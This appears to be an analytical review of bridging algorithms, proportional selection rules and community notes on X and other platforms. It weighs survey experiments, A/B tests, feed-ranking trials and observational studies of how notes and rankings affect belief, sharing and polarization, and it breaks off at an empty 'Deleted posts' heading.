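Bridging rules are designed to find items that people in every group can accept. An organiser summarising a consultation in five statements may instead want each sizeable group of like-minded participants to support at least one of the five. This is proportional representation, and choosing the statements is the same problem as electing a committee by approval votes.

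Justified representation, a minimum standard from voting theory, can be applied to a set of selected statements. If n people choose k statements, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve one of the k places. The selection meets the standard if, in every group of at least that size who all approve of the same statement, at least one member approves of a selected statement.

In a simple example, 100 people, half from each of two parties, must choose four statements, so 25 people can claim one of the four places. The same 70 people, 35 from each party, approve of four mild statements. The other 30, 15 from each party, approve only of a fifth statement, which nobody else likes. The minimum rule gives each mild statement 70% and the fifth 30%, so it selects the four mild ones and leaves 30 people without a statement they approve of. Replacing any one of the four with the fifth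 would give everyone at least one statement they approve of. Counting approval by party can't reveal the people left out, because they are split evenly between the parties.

Justified representation is a weak standard because one satisfied member is enough for a whole group. Hafid and colleagues repeat a standard example with three people and three places. Two of the people approve of statements α and α′, while the third approves of β and β′. The selection α, β and β′ satisfies the standard, although it gives two places to one person and one place to two people. Balanced justified representation rules this out. It must be possible to assign the same number of people to each selected statement, as nearly as the numbers allow, without leaving any group that could claim a place assigned entirely to statements its members don't approve of. (The definition that Hafid and colleagues print is stricter.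 Read literally, it requires the selection of every statement with enough supporters, a test that one of their own worked examples fails.)

These standards matter for feeds, summaries and lists, which have several places to share out. They barely constrain the choice of a single correction under a post, because when k is 1, only a group containing everyone is large enough to claim the place. Polis reports both rank statements by group-informed consensus and identify the statements that best characterise each group, based on the ratio of approval inside the group to approval outside it.

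### A comparison of selection rules

Hafid and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters in practice by comparing several of the rules on data from Remesh, where people answer an open question and vote on some of one another's answers. The six questions were about protest, such as what makes a protest appropriate, and each had 105 to 307 participants from the US public. Participants placed themselves in one of five categories, from very liberal to very conservative. Each person had voted on only a few answers, so a model predicted the missing votes.

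The researchers separated the questions by difficulty. On four of them, choosing five answers at random left fewer than 5% of participants without an answer they approved of, so almost any rule would do well. On the other two, which the researchers called controversial, it left more than 20% without one.

They compared the following rules:

- the answers with the most approvals (a rule the study calls "engagement", although it doesn't count clicks or shares);
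- bridging, by minimum approval across the political groups;
- a diversity rule that covers as wide a range of voting patterns as possible;
- approximate versions of justified and balanced justified representation;
- DiverseBJR, the researchers' own version of the balanced rule, which also tries to avoid near-duplicates.

On the controversial questions, choosing the most approved answers represented participants no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. The most popular answers tended to have similar supporters, so each additional answer reached few new people. Bridging consistently did better than choosing the most approved answers, especially with very small selections, but it usually left out more people than the proportional rules. DiverseBJR typically gave the largest gains when the selection had two or three answers. With somewhat larger selections, the diversity rule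 could do better than both standard proportional rules.

Bridging did best on consensus, which the study measured as the highest minimum approval across groups among the selected answers. The bridging rule maximises this quantity, so it was guaranteed to score highest. The proportional rules scored about the same as simple approval counts, which suggests that sharing out places proportionally need not exclude broadly acceptable answers.

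The results are modest evidence against using bridging alone to summarise a debate. They depend heavily on two controversial questions and on predicted votes. They also concern the minimum rule, so they don't show how the note intercept or the Polis formula would perform. Hafid and colleagues report that their findings hold in a second data set, from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK with complete votes, but they had to leave bridging out because the public version of that data doesn't include political leanings. The evidence that bridging represents fewer people than proportional rules therefore comes only from the Remesh data.

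### Does bridging suppress conflict?

Unlike bridging rules, proportional rules reserve places for dissenters. Clyde (2022) objects to bridging-based ranking as a whole on similar grounds in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Clyde was responding to the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), an early version of Ovadya's proposal.

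Clyde worries most about over-optimisation. A platform that measures success by how little people are divided can improve its result by making opposing views less visible, without helping people understand each other better. He asks whether climate campaigners should soften alarming news to suit such a system. He thinks some positions that look extreme are necessary to move a society forward, and that a ranking formula must not trade away the right to dissent for lower polarisation.

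Clyde also questions the comparison with citizens' assemblies, where people often become less polarised after deliberating together for a few days. He thinks these assemblies are democratic because their members leave with opinions they have thought through and can endorse. People who scroll through a ranked feed see the output of a calculation without having taken part in any such discussion. Nudging them towards agreement could cut short an argument that citizens in a democracy need to have.

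Another objection, implicit in Clyde's article, is that bridging gives power to whoever defines the divisions. For example, dividing one camp into three clusters reversed the order of notes C and D, and the minimum rule left out the 30 people because the only labels were party labels. Learning the divisions from ratings gives that power to the raters instead.

Defenders of bridging reply that it aims to make conflict more productive, with more understanding and trust between opponents, and doesn't require people to agree or move to the centre. They also argue that the status quo deserves the same scrutiny. Ovadya wants the public to decide collectively what ranking rewards. In the Belfer Center post, he rejects leaving the choice to each user because individual settings would not change what politicians and journalists gain from divisive content.

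These replies clarify the purpose of bridging, but they don't fully answer Clyde, because he worries about what happens when a platform optimises a measure. None of the formulas in use can distinguish a statement that helps opponents argue well from one that avoids the argument, since either can win approval from both sides. Defenders concede that some divides may not be worth bridging, that destructive conflict has sometimes driven social change, and that left and right can share a prejudice against a minority. A bridging rule would reward that shared prejudice unless the platform added some other constraint.

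The objection is weaker when bridging selects replies to a post without affecting the post itself. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) defends this use on free-speech grounds. Counterspeech, which answers harmful or false speech, is the preferred alternative to censorship in US legal tradition. But it often fails because the people who saw the falsehood never see the answer or don't believe it.

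Peng and Grimmelmann imagine a false claim that one group tends to believe and another tends to doubt. A reply that only the believers like probably repeats the claim. One that only the doubters like may well be correct, but it is unlikely to change the believers' minds. If both groups approve of a reply, it probably corrects the claim in terms that the believers accept. Peng and Grimmelmann go as far as to say that, in a polarised setting, counterspeech can correct misinformation if and only if it is bridging.

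They then consider how different theories of free speech would judge this. If speech matters because it helps people find the truth, counterspeech is valuable only when it persuades, and bridging selects for persuasion. If speech matters because individuals should make up their own minds, a note gives readers another view without removing the first. If speech matters for self-government, the chief danger is concentrated power, which bridging reduces by letting users' votes decide which replies to promote.

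Peng and Grimmelmann also compare bridging with the fairness doctrine, a 1949 US Federal Communications Commission rule that required broadcasters to cover contrasting views on important public issues. The commission never found a clear standard for which issues were important enough or which views deserved airtime, and there is evidence that some stations avoided controversial subjects altogether. A bridging algorithm applies a rule set before any dispute begins, and it doesn't need an official to judge what each side said.

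This is a good argument for using bridging to choose notes, but "if and only if" is too strong. Like Coleman's defence of the rule, the two-group model leaves out readers in neither group. It also treats approval as a sign of persuasion, but a rater can find a note fair and well sourced and still believe the post. The raters who represent the believers volunteered to judge corrections, so they may be more open to correction than the people who share the post.

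## Randomised experiments on notes and on social media feeds

Experimenters can measure how notes affect users by showing notes to some users chosen at random and hiding them from others. Volunteer raters' approval isn't enough to establish how notes affect everyone else. To test the bridging rule itself, experimenters have to compare what it selects with what another rule would have selected, and few have done so.

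### Showing a note

Wojcik and colleagues, who built the Birdwatch algorithm at Twitter, also ran survey experiments on Twitter users outside the pilot. The last, in April 2022, had 15,935 respondents and used 46 notes. A control group saw potentially misleading tweets on their own, and a treatment group saw them with notes. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a sentence summarising the tweet's main claim and another summarising the note's. A third group saw tweets with notes and judged how helpful the notes were.

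Overall, people who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with the tweet. The paper's regression models also give rough figures by party. (The agreement rates below are unweighted, so they don't reproduce the 26% exactly.)

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the tweet, no note shown | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Agree with the tweet, note shown | 22% | 19% | 19% |
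| Agree with the note's claim, no note shown | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Agree with the note's claim, note shown | 72% | 57% | 54% |
| Find the note at least somewhat helpful | 78% | 53% | 48% |

Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes reduced belief in the tweets by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them. But Democrats were much more likely to accept the notes' claims, and 30 percentage points more likely to call the notes helpful. The helpfulness gap is surprising because all 46 notes had scored fairly well with raters of differing viewpoints. Perhaps the volunteers at one end of the rating scale were not typical Republicans, or the raters' main disagreement did not quite follow party lines.

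The notes in the survey also differed from those Twitter would have published. They needed an intercept of only 0.30, so some fell short of the 0.40 threshold for Helpful status. The researchers removed three notes with factual errors to avoid misinforming respondents. That was ethically right, but it means the survey doesn't show what happens when a wrong note passes.

The result also depends on what people are asked. When Wojcik and colleagues asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether its main claim was right, they found no significant effect of the notes. They guess that some people accept that a claim is false but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

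Survey respondents who have just read a correction may answer more carefully than they would behave while scrolling. Twitter's A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a live product, avoids this problem. From late July to late September 2022, the company made notes with Helpful status visible to 20% of US users and hid them from a control group. About 2.4 million users in the test group paused on at least one tweet with a note.

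Wojcik and colleagues report that users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweets. Their best estimates for three successive two-week periods were between 28% and 34%. In the middle period, likes fell from 1.76 to 1.19 per hundred views, and reposts from 0.42 to 0.30. Quote tweets, in which users repost with a comment, fell by 14–27%. The data were too sparse to show whether notes changed how many people followed the people who posted the tweets.

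This is strong evidence that notes reduce sharing by the people who see them. The margins of error are less reliable, because the calculation treats every view as independent even though one person can account for many views and one popular tweet for thousands. Delays in Twitter's data processing also put some users in the wrong group, which would make the measured effect too small. The test measured behaviour per view, but how much a note limits a post's total spread depends on when the note arrives, which is a question for observational studies.

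### Notes compared with warning labels

A platform could label a post as misleading without explaining why. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared such labels with explanatory notes. They showed 1,810 Americans, balanced by political leaning, 36 posts, half of them misleading. A control group saw the posts alone. The other participants saw the misleading posts with either a label saying that expert fact-checkers had found the post misleading, the same label attributed to community fact-checkers, or a real note from X that explained what was wrong.

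| | Trust in the fact-check (0–100) | Rise in how misleading the post seemed (points of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 59 | 7.1 |
| Community label | 57 | 6.0 |
| Community note | 63 | 9.6 |

People trusted the notes most. They trusted the community label slightly less than the expert one, so the advantage of notes seems to come from the explanation, not from ordinary users having written it. Drolsbach and colleagues draw the same conclusion. However, they had no condition in which experts supplied an explanation, as professional fact-checkers usually do. The experiment therefore supports replacing bare labels with notes, but not fact-checkers' articles.

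The notes again worked better on one side. Biden supporters gave them an average trust rating of 68, and Trump supporters gave them 58. The gap was wider for misleading posts that suited the participant's own politics. On those posts, replacing an expert label with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden supporters and 2.3 among Trump supporters.

Drolsbach and colleagues found that notes changed people's judgement of the post as a whole, whereas Wojcik and colleagues did not. Drolsbach's team asked how misleading the post was, a question that may leave less room for the "larger truth" reading than asking whether it was accurate.

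Every note in their experiment and in the A/B test had already passed X's bridging algorithm. One team compared these notes with a label, and the other compared them with no note at all. Neither team tested notes chosen in a different way, so a good note picked by an editor might have done as well.

### Choosing the note by bridging

The only direct comparison of selection rules comes from an earlier survey by Wojcik and colleagues, in December 2021. It had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes picked by several candidate algorithms, including the pilot's original 84% rule. Notes chosen by that rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41% for notes chosen by matrix factorization.

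The groups of notes behind this apparently large advantage for bridging were not well matched. The 84% rule had selected nearly all the notes in the survey, accounting for 4,027 of the 4,512 responses in the agreement analysis. Matrix factorization had selected notes accounting for only 1,081. If each note appeared about equally often, matrix factorization had selected nine or ten notes, few enough for one or two unusually persuasive ones to affect the result.

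The notes were also attached to different tweets. The paper's unweighted models imply these rates of agreement:

| | Agree with the tweet, no note shown | Agree with the tweet, note shown |
|---|---|---|
| Notes chosen by the 84% rule | 23% | 20% |
| Notes chosen by matrix factorization | 32% | 21% |

When people saw the note, agreement was almost the same in both rows. The effects differ because baseline agreement was higher for the tweets whose notes matrix factorization had chosen. This may mean that bridging finds notes on claims people really do believe, which would be useful. It may also mean that any competent note would have had a larger effect on those tweets, because there was more false belief to correct.

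The team also used this survey to choose the algorithm, and when researchers keep the best of several candidates, its measured advantage is usually partly luck. The April survey, with new notes, gave a lower figure of 26%. The figure may have fallen because the earlier result was partly luck or because the bar for including notes was lower. The April survey also had no notes chosen by the old rule for comparison.

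Matrix factorization also seemed to find notes with wider appeal. Among Republicans, 47% found its notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with 35% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Among Democrats, the figures were 75% and 71%. A bridging rule should produce this pattern, but the margin of error on the 47% is about 12 percentage points either way.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence for bridging as a way to choose notes. A better experiment would take tweets that have several proposed notes, use each rule to select one, and show respondents one of the selected notes at random. Every rule would then be tested on the same false beliefs. The experimenters would also need to count how many tweets each rule leaves without a note, because a strict rule can have the larger effect per note and still correct fewer people if fewer notes are published.

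### Five alternative feeds

Notes appear under a small share of posts, but a feed's ranking determines most of what a user sees. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people in the United States over the six months from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election. Three came from a competition with academic judges, and the organisers chose the other two.

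Participants installed a Chrome browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group, whose posts also went through the server but were not changed. Each ranking had about 1,400 people, and the control group had twice as many.

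The five rankings were:

- Uprank Bridging, which moved posts and comments up if software detected reasoning, personal stories, curiosity, compassion, respect or shared interests in them.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which did the same and also moved posts and comments down for insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
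- Diverse Approval, which replaced posts about politics and social issues with posts on such issues that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- Add News, which inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

Only Diverse Approval is bridging-based ranking in the sense of rewarding approval across a divide. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names score posts by their wording rather than by who likes them, so a compassionate post that appeals only to Democrats would do well under both.

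Stray and colleagues registered in advance a main analysis that pooled the five. It found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small change. They measured polarization by combining how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The gap in warmth between the parties was about 40 points and shrank by about 1.5, but this change on its own was significant only at the looser 10% level.

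For comparison, Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization narrowed the gap by an average of 5.4 points. Most of those were one-off exercises, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could repeat them on a large scale. A ranking change can reach every user and stay in place. Stray and colleagues also estimate that the 1.5-point change equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization, though few individuals would notice it.

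About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer towards the other. Both changes narrow the gap, but not everyone who wants less hostility would count feeling cooler towards one's own party as progress.

The researchers found no significant effects on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, on measures such as whether they had learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world.

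The statistical evidence for the worse experience is stronger than for the fall in polarization. Stray and colleagues had registered ten primary outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. A strict correction for ten tests would lower the threshold to 0.5%. The fall in polarization, with a p-value of roughly 2%, would then no longer be significant, but the change in reported experience still would be.

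### What each ranking did

The separate results differ more than you would expect from the pooled figures. In the table, an asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level. Effects on polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations.

| | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
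| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |

Two rankings significantly reduced polarization. One promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other, Add News, added news without directly demoting anything. Uprank Bridging alone had no significant effect, but Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its effect from that of the ranking that also demoted toxic posts. The results therefore don't show that demoting hostility matters more than promoting kindness. Readers who saw Add News did not score better on questions about the news.

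Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline in reported experience. Both added posts to participants' feeds from accounts they did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that such posts might displace content people value, and that people can find news and challenges to their beliefs unpleasant.

The pooled effects on time are harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together raised time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and lowered it by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. They conclude that less divisive ranking need not conflict with a platform's commercial interests. But these figures, and the pooled counts of likes, shares and other actions, are almost identical, to three decimal places, to those reported for the two Uprank rankings alone. The paper does not explain the match. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X would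 be 0.13 minutes, less than half the reported figure. Until the match is explained, the separate estimates are safer to use.

### Ranking by predicted approval from both parties

Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and was the only ranking that reduced time on X, by about a sixth of the three-minute daily average. Likes, shares and other actions on X also fell by about half an action a day. The results for Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to bridging, therefore contradict the claim in the paper's subtitle that less polarization is possible "without sacrificing engagement".

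The system used a classifier to find posts about political or social issues in the user's feed, then replaced them with posts from a shared pool drawn from news media, civil society groups, politicians and the sources used for Challenging Stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging each party's average supporter would find a post. Only posts that scored at least 3 out of 5 for each party entered the pool. The system favoured posts whose lowest party score was high, which is the minimum rule applied to predictions instead of votes.

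The result is weak evidence against bridging because the estimate of −0.011 has a standard error of 0.018. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.046 to a rise of about 0.024, a range that includes the effects of the two successful rankings. A true effect would have had to be about 0.05 for the experiment to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, and none of the five rankings had an estimate that large.

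No one had systematically checked the language model's scores either, so some of the posts may not have appealed to both parties. A bridging system on a large platform could use millions of actual reactions, which the researchers had no access to.

Diverse Approval also started late, reaching X and Reddit on 5 October and Facebook on 21 October, whereas the rankings based on wording started on 6 September. When the pre-election survey opened on 29 October, participants had used the altered Facebook feed for about a week. For the first two weeks on X, a bug limited the ranking to people who visited x.com rather than the old twitter.com address. The team kept adjusting the sources and filters until mid-November. However, Add News started on the same dates and did reduce polarization, so the late start can't be the whole explanation.

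The fall in time on X may be due more to replacing posts than to bridging. Diverse Approval removed every political or social post the classifier found, including those from accounts the user followed, and inserted posts from the same pool for everyone. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts, but time on X rose. It replaced only about a fifth of the feed and tailored some of its choices to the user's own views. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the approval rule.

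In a cleaner test, two groups would see replacement posts from the same pool. The researchers would choose one group's posts by predicted approval from both parties and the other's by predicted overall popularity. They could first check the predictions by asking Democrats and Republicans to rate a sample of the posts.

### Demoting hostile posts

The nearest precedent for the trial changed feeds based on hostility instead of approval. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues also used a browser extension, altering the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between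 the parties. The researchers treated a post as polarizing if it had at least four. About a tenth of the posts in an ordinary feed met this test.

Two experiments ran side by side, each with its own control group. After three days of unaltered use, the extension pushed polarizing posts far down one treatment group's feeds for a week, cutting exposure to them by 91%. For the other treatment group, it inserted extra polarizing posts, raising exposure by 23%.

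| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Warmth towards the other party after the week (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these effects are significant, and changing exposure in opposite directions produced opposite results, so chance is a less likely explanation. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the week, so they were probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the number of visits, time spent, likes or reposts. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few probably guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

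Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with this 2.1 and suggest that research of this kind may be giving replicable results. However, the 2.1 is extra warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a reduction in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. About half of that reduction came from less warmth towards one's own party, so the five-ranking trial probably raised warmth towards the other party by less than one point.

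Part of the difference may be due to how much exposure participants had. Those in the longer trial spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension ran, and did much of their other browsing of the platforms on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues told people to use X every day and only in the browser. Their participants kept the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half had it open for less than 20. They also recruited only people whose feeds contained some politics.

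Stray and colleagues point to large earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram in which polarization did not measurably change when researchers removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or restored chronological order. Together with Piccardi and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that the hostility of posts may matter more than their order or whether they come from the reader's own side.

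A platform could demote hostile posts without a bridging rule, but the two methods would treat some posts differently. An angry post about corruption might win approval from both parties, so bridging would promote it even if a hostility filter demoted it. A calm partisan post would pass the filter but win little approval from the other side, so bridging would not promote it.

### Tests inside Facebook

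Facebook is the only company known to have tried ranking by cross-group approval on its own platform, and the public knows about it only from leaked documents. Thorburn and Ovadya describe a test on comment ranking in *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023). They write that comments which diverse audiences reacted to positively tended to be better, and that users reported a far smaller share of them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence.

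This finding supports using diverse approval to recognise good comments. It doesn't establish that ranking comments by this measure improved conversations or attitudes, which would require comparing users who saw comments ranked in different ways. Thorburn and Ovadya give no sample sizes or effect sizes, and both advocate the method. Thorburn later helped build the Diverse Approval ranking.

Other leaked tests concern engagement-based ranking. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely stopped ranking the News Feed for 0.05% of users, according to Social Media Today's *So what have we learned from the latest disclosure of internal Facebook*. Engagement dropped and people hid 50% more posts, so an unranked feed was evidently worse for many of them. An undated Facebook plan proposed to stop using predicted reshares to rank any content. It described the change as having "proven effects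 on misinformation" and included measuring both inflammatory content and the number of visits. Gizmodo lists another leaked document about a ranking experiment meant to reduce inflammatory content and misinformation in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

These tests show that a company can run such experiments on live feeds, with real reactions and on both phones and computers. Only the test on comments involved bridging.

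### Changes that trials on individual users miss

In all the feed trials by outside researchers, the participants were a tiny fraction of each platform's users. A politician or journalist posting on X in October 2024 did not know that a few thousand people were seeing a different feed, and had no reason to write differently. The researchers could therefore change only which existing posts participants saw.

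This is a serious gap for bridging, because Ovadya's case for it depends mostly on how people who write posts would respond, and a trial on individual readers doesn't measure that response. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect than the one they measured, since authors would adapt, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and the change would also reach phones.

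They may be right, but authors could also adapt in less welcome ways. Some might avoid contentious subjects, as Clyde fears. Where software judges the wording, others could make the same attack but add a personal story and a respectful phrase. Readers might also react differently once such posts are common, or move to a rival platform with a livelier feed. The trials provide no evidence on the net effect of these responses.

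Twitter's A/B test of notes has the same limit. It shows that readers share a post less when they see a note under it, but it can't show whether authors post fewer false claims because they expect a note, or whether readers come to trust posts without notes more than they should. Both effects would also occur in the control group, since its members read the same authors.

Platforms could test directly how ranking changes what authors write. A platform could choose some authors at random, let cross-party approval determine how widely their posts spread among all readers, and tell them about the change. It could then compare what they write over the following months with what other authors write. It could also change the ranking for everyone in some regions but not others, so that authors and their readers mostly face the same rule. Outside researchers can't run either trial with a browser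 extension, because the platform controls how many people an author reaches.

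## Observational studies of how notes affect the spread of posts

Twitter's A/B test did not establish how much notes limit a post's total spread. Outside researchers have studied this by following real posts. They can't choose at random which posts get a note, so they have to estimate how far each noted post would have spread without one.

### Building a comparison from similar posts

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. They recorded each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for three weeks. Of these posts, 6,757 got a note with Helpful status. The researchers built comparisons from the other 33,321, which never displayed one.

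A single post without a note would be a poor comparison, because it might be less popular or already fading. Slaughter and colleagues instead gave each noted post a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several posts without a displayed note. Software chose the weights w_j to minimise the sum of squared differences

Σ (Y_t − Σ_j w_j·Y_jt)²

where Y_t is the noted post's count at time t and Y_jt is the count for comparison post j. The sum covers up to 12 hours before the note attached. It includes all four kinds of engagement, the author's follower count and the shape of the repost chains. A regression then adjusts for any mismatch that remains. Once the note is up, the gap between the post and its control is the estimated effect.

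Suppose a post has 600 reposts an hour before its note appears and 1,000 when it appears. One comparison post had 400 and 800 at those times, and another had 800 and 1,200, so their equally weighted average matches the noted post at both times. Two days later the comparison posts average 1,800 reposts, while the noted post has 1,440. The note has prevented 360 reposts, which is 45% of the 800 expected after it appeared and 20% of the 1,800 expected in total.

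The real estimates, measured 48 hours after the note attached, differ in the same way:

| | Fall in later engagement | Fall in total engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The average noted post ended with 1,975 reposts, compared with 2,234 for its control. The 46.1% fall in reposts is not directly comparable with the 25–34% in the A/B test, which measured behaviour per view. Dividing the remaining reposts by the remaining views (0.539 ÷ 0.865) gives a fall of about 38% per view, and the same calculation for likes gives 35%. The two methods agree fairly well, and the rest of the fall comes from fewer people seeing the post.

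Posts with notes also spread through shorter chains of reposts than control posts that grew by the same amount. This suggests that notes influence people who see a post through others more than they influence the author's own followers.

Slaughter and colleagues checked their results in several ways. When they pretended that each note had been attached an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, as expected. Their conclusions also held when they built controls only from posts whose proposed notes had scored highly, and when they matched posts by meaning as well as popularity. Figures in the first preprint differ because they later corrected a software error, and the correction changed the average effects by no more than 8%.

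These checks can't rule out every other cause. If a news report debunks a claim, raters may approve a note that cites the report just as other users lose interest in the post. The method would then attribute the whole decline to the note.

### Early and late notes

Slaughter and colleagues also split the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column below gives the share of reposts that were still to come when the note appeared, calculated by dividing the fall in total reposts by the fall in later reposts.

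| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Early notes prevent more spread mainly because more of the spread is still to come when they appear. Between the first and third rows, the reduction in later reposts shrinks by about a fifth, while the share of reposts still to come shrinks by more than three quarters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because posts that get a note quickly may differ in other ways from those that get one after two days.

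Very late notes may even draw attention to old posts. In the slowest group, later views were 13.6% higher and later replies 27% higher than the controls predicted. Likes still fell by 22.2%, so the extra attention doesn't seem to have been approval.

### No clear fall at the roll-out

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examines more broadly whether misleading tweets got fewer retweets and likes in total after Twitter made notes public. The data cover 30,267 English tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. Ordinary users couldn't see notes during most of the pilot, so tweets from that time give a baseline.

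Their main method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group over time with the change in another. After the US launch in October 2022, tweets with a Helpful note got 35.5% fewer retweets and 33.2% fewer likes than expected from the trend among other tweets that contributors had called misleading.

Chuai and colleagues repeated the comparison with tweets that contributors had called *not* misleading. Retweets of these tweets were down by 39.5% even though no notes appeared on them, so something other than the display of notes must have caused the drop. When the researchers compared tweets that had Helpful notes directly with these apparently accurate tweets, they found no significant effect.

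The study found no significant effect on total spread, but this doesn't show that notes had no effect. The published coefficient implies a fall in retweets of about 17%, with a 95% interval from a 41% fall to a 17% rise.

Another test in the roll-out study is harder to reconcile with a large benefit. It compared tweets whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with tweets whose notes scored just below it. If public notes greatly reduced total retweets, the tweets just above the threshold should have had fewer. Instead, they had an estimated 17% more, with an interval from 8% fewer to 48% more.

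The researchers had only each tweet's final totals, so they couldn't separate retweets before the note from those after it. Musk also took over Twitter three weeks after the US launch, although controlling for this didn't change the result. After the worldwide launch, retweets fell for both misleading and accurate tweets, partly because contributors had begun checking a different set of authors. The researchers could retrieve only 82.6% of the tweets with Helpful notes, and deleted tweets were missing, so they would have missed any benefit from authors taking false posts down.

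### Following reposts minute by minute

Some of the same researchers later obtained the timing data that the roll-out study lacked. For *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected repost counts for the first 36 hours of 237,180 English posts written between October 2022 and June 2024. Of these posts, 36,082 had displayed a note.

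The researchers paired noted posts with similar posts that had no displayed note, matching on features such as follower numbers, topic and sentiment. They treated each comparison post as if a note had appeared on it at the same time as on its partner. They then compared reposts in the four hours before that time with reposts in the twelve hours after it.

Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. The effect remained when the researchers allowed the two groups to diverge after display by twice the largest gap seen beforehand. A news report that appeared at the same time as the note could bias this estimate too.

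The reduction in total reposts was much smaller, at 14.9% for the average noted post and 10.1% for the median one. The average post got 1,792 reposts in 36 hours instead of a predicted 2,222. The combined total was therefore 19% lower than predicted, which is more than 14.9% because posts with many reposts count for more in the total.

The 2026 study supports Slaughter and colleagues' finding about who responds to notes. Reposts fell by 68.2% among users who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among those who had. Notes also had a weaker effect on posts from accounts with many followers and on posts about health or politics.

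Political leaning made no measurable difference to how reposters responded, with falls of 62.5% on the left and 62.6% on the right. Slaughter and colleagues found larger falls for right-leaning posts (55.1%) than for left-leaning ones (41.8%). Neither result fits the survey finding that Republicans rate notes as less helpful, though people may dislike a note and still decide not to share the post.

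Slaughter and colleagues found that notes had larger effects on posts with pictures or videos. It is unclear whether Chuai and colleagues agree, because they report a smaller effect for such posts in their results section but describe media as amplifying the effect in their discussion.

### Deleted posts

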